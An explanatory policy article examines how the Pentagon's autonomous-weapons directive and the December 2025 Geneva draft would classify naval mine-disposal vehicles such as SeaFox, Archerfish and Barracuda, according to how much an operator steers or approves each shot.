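The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it gives laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples. An earlier version had the same exclusion, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. SeaFox and Archerfish seem to fall under this exclusion, because a pilot steers them to the mine through a glass-fibre cable that does the same job as a guidance wire.

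However, the exclusion depends on whether a person steers the vehicle, not on the cable. SeaFox can travel to a stored position alone, and Archerfish covers the first part of its trip automatically, but the pilot normally takes over for the approach to the object, so the exclusion probably still applies. It would probably stop applying if BAE's planned recognition software brought several Archerfish to their objects while an operator only approved the shots. Archerfish would then be a semi-autonomous weapon despite the fibre, because nobody would be guiding it by hand.

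This would add obligations without requiring senior approval. The controls would have to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does, and the Navy would have to test the vehicle rigorously in realistic conditions. Such a rule does not guarantee testing, however. The Pentagon's testing office asked the Navy for years to finish evaluating Archerfish, without success.

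### Barracuda and a single approval

Barracuda finds the object again, sends a picture and waits for an operator's approval before firing. That closely matches the directive's description of a semi-autonomous weapon, in which software may identify possible targets and present them to an operator. The acoustic link's low data rate does not affect this classification, but it may matter under another rule, which requires controls that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about targets. One picture chosen by the software might not be enough, though the directive sets no minimum amount of information.

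The exemption from senior review covers only semi-autonomous weapons with no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If Barracuda can already work autonomously, as the Navy's program manager said, it would probably still be exempt while the Navy has no plan to use that ability, because the exemption depends on intended use. A selectable automatic mode would require a review, even if a later software update added it.

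The vehicle is harder to classify if the operator approves the attack before launch, as Defense News described in 2019. The directive also treats a homing weapon that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that its users follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in its search area. The Navy could argue that it meets this condition on an empty seabed, with a position accurate to a couple of metres. That would be much harder to argue among oil drums, but the directive does not specify how high the probability must be.

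The directive also does not specify how much the operator must know about an object before selecting it. Target selection means identifying a target for engagement, but not necessarily in the minehunter's sense of "identifying", which usually involves seeing the object on camera. An operator could apparently select a sonar contact that nobody has seen. Barracuda would then count as semi-autonomous under the directive, even though software made the judgment that a SeaFox pilot makes from video.

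An officer might go further and select all 200 contacts from a search as one group, with the software firing only at those it classified as mines. Pentagon reviewers ought to reject this, because the officer does not want to attack the 190 that are drums and the software would be choosing the targets. An officer who wanted every minelike contact destroyed, which BAE says is normal with Archerfish, would have a much stronger claim to have selected them all.

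The directive is clearer about a lost link. Software may choose when to fire at a target that an operator has selected, so Barracuda would not become autonomous if an approval stayed valid for a few minutes after the link failed. A weapon that cannot finish the attack within the intended time and area has to stop or obtain new instructions, so without a link it has to stop. The directive does not cover what should then happen to the live charge on the seabed.

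### A vehicle that fires without approval

A vehicle that identified and destroyed a mine without anyone's approval would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, unless the Navy found an exclusion or exemption.

The directive's exclusion for mines most naturally refers to mines that American forces lay, because it appears in a list of other things that might count as weapons, such as unguided munitions and cyber capabilities. The exclusion for unexploded ordnance is presumably there so that an old bomb that goes off by itself does not count as an autonomous attack. Neither exclusion mentions weapons used to destroy mines or ordnance.

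The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and the Navy would do better to argue that the vehicle is not one. A robot that places a demolition charge on an old shell is arguably a tool for removing a hazard. The argument is weaker for Barracuda, which has a built-in warhead that a warship would use to destroy enemy weapons in wartime. The Pentagon's testers have already assessed the lethality of another neutralizer's warhead, SeaFox's, against mines.

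Several exemptions from senior review concern weapons that attack objects, but none fits mine clearance well.

| Exemption | Would it cover a vehicle that fires at mines by itself? |
|---|---|
| Supervised defence of bases or crewed ships against urgent or mass attacks on them | Hardly, since a mine on the seabed is not an attack that the crew must intercept, though a mine drifting towards an anchored ship comes closer |
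| Supervised defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | Perhaps, for a mine that threatens the uncrewed boat, but not for clearing a lane for tankers |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | No, because the vehicle fires a shaped charge |

The supervised exemptions also require that an operator can step in and stop the attack, which is difficult to guarantee over an acoustic link. They also undercut the argument that the directive covers only weapons that attack people, because weapons that attack objects would then need no exemptions.

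A vehicle that fires at mines without a person's approval would therefore most likely need approval from senior officials, which it could get. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the new version added no major limits on developing them. The reviewers would want evidence that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that the software works against an enemy who uses decoys. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and a blocked strait might well qualify.

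The directive does not require senior review until just before formal development, so the Office of Naval Research could probably experiment with automatic firing on a test range without it. The general rules on design and testing would still apply.

For shipping, the directive's weakest point may be its focus on preventing "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. It gives this as the reason developers must make failures rare and limit their consequences. Software that mistakes a live mine for a rock uses no force, so the error would matter only under the general requirement that the weapon do its job.

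The Pentagon has still disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A defense official declined to discuss individual weapons.

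### The revision ordered in June 2026

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews afterward. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

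Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a quick update to the directive could compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. For mine disposal, testing is probably the more immediate worry, because the Archerfish trials found a serious fault in the fibre link, while the directive's phrase about human judgment is already loose enough to allow nearly any arrangement. The Senate's draft defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Those rules would not apply to Barracuda as long as an operator approves each shot.

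Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, which may not be precise enough for different kinds of target groups. A list of sonar contacts is one example. The Pentagon could resolve this for mines with one sentence stating whether an operator may select an unidentified object.

### The draft from Geneva

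The directive binds only the American military, but the Geneva talks could eventually produce rules that also bind other navies, including those of Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons in armed conflict. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

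*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the 18 December 2025 working draft of the treaty's group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The experts agreed on this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was final until they agreed on everything. The definition may have changed since then. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer draft from June 2026, and the group's chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations that the group adopted its final report, including elements for a future agreement, on 4 September.

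The December wording would sort disposal vehicles much as the directive does.

| Vehicle | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers it by fibre and fires | Excluded as manually guided | Not autonomous, because a person identifies the target |
| It sends a picture and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Not autonomous, because a person intervenes before it fires |
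| An operator approves a contact before launch | Probably semi-autonomous if the area is uncluttered | Unclear, depending on whether approval before launch counts as intervention |
| It fires without approval | Autonomous, senior review | Autonomous, if a mine counts as a target |

The Geneva wording concerns what a weapon can do, while the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what its users intend. If engineers left a working automatic mode in Barracuda that the Navy had no plans to use, the Geneva wording could cover the vehicle even though the Pentagon's exemption might still apply.

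The December description refers to "a target" without limiting the term to people, so the word "lethal" in the name does not necessarily exclude a weapon that only destroys mines. The description's opening words, still in square brackets, are more likely to matter because they would confine it to the scope of the treaty. Clearance in Hormuz during a war would fall within that scope, while the peacetime detonation of old British mines in the Fehmarn Belt presumably would not.

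Delegates have argued over details that matter for mine disposal. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that in September 2025 they discussed Red Cross wording on the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey later said that references to control and human judgment in the final report should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. This would clearly allow a disposal vehicle to travel and search automatically. Turkey did not specify how much control must remain, so it is unclear whether the vehicle could also fire automatically.

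The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A new international rule on autonomous weapons is therefore unlikely to affect disposal vehicles before the end of 2028, though existing law on the conduct of war applies to them.

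The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, a vehicle that fires at mines by itself would be restricted, or prohibited if its software were erratic enough to count as unpredictable. Without published error rates, a manufacturer would have difficulty showing that its software was not that erratic.

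### Whether a mine is an easy case

The simplest argument for letting software destroy mines is that mines are unoccupied. Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons concerns machines that decide to kill people, and navies clear mines to save lives. The Red Cross similarly wants to ban systems that target people but only restrict others. This is a good reason for lighter rules, but a mine is still a target. The argument also applies only if the object is a mine, which the software has to establish.

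A better argument compares the vehicle with the weapon it destroys. The directive excludes sea mines, which attack ships without anyone's approval, so it seems odd that software should need the consent of three senior officials to destroy one. Other law does regulate minelaying, however. The comparison is also fairest when the only alternative to automatic firing is to leave the mine in place, and usually an operator can approve firing a few minutes later. The argument is much stronger if an enemy jams the radio and ships have to pass.

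Influence sweeping, in which nobody approves individual targets, is a weaker precedent because the gear cannot blow up a harmless object, whereas a disposal vehicle can. Firing at a drum would lose the navy only the vehicle, but hitting a gas pipeline, a wreck with human remains or another navy's underwater vehicle would be a serious loss. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers objects as well as people. Planners cannot keep the vehicle away from pipelines and wrecks that are missing from the chart, so the objection is strongest in busy or poorly surveyed water.

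The software is unlikely to mistake a diver for a mine, but it might detonate a mine while a diver is working nearby. The Financial Times reported that divers could attach charges by hand in the same Hormuz clearance operation that used robotic craft. The explosion of a large bottom mine endangers a diver at a considerable distance, whether a person or software sets it off.

An operator's approval does not by itself prevent this, since the camera shows little besides the mine. Either the operator must know where the divers are, or someone who does must be able to stop any shot. A vehicle that fires by itself could also work under this arrangement, as long as a stop order could reach it. The objection therefore applies less to automatic identification than to loss of contact. It applies equally to a vehicle whose link fails while an operator's approval is still valid.

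Critics can also object that a vehicle built to destroy mines could be used against other targets. Software that searches for stored shapes could be given new ones, such as a cable junction or a moored underwater vehicle. Because the charge is small, a neutralizer the size of Barracuda could probably hole a pipeline but is unlikely to sink a warship. This misuse does not depend on automation, since a pilot could steer a SeaFox into a pipeline today. But automatic firing would remove the person who might refuse, and would let one team attack many objects at once.

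If the Pentagon had approved a vehicle to fire at mines by itself, giving it a substantially different set of targets would require a new senior review. This rule does not apply to semi-autonomous vehicles, which don't need that approval. If the Navy programmed Barracuda, or the larger vehicle Raytheon is developing from it, to recognize seabed cables and kept an operator to approve each shot, the directive would require a legal review and testing, but no senior approval.
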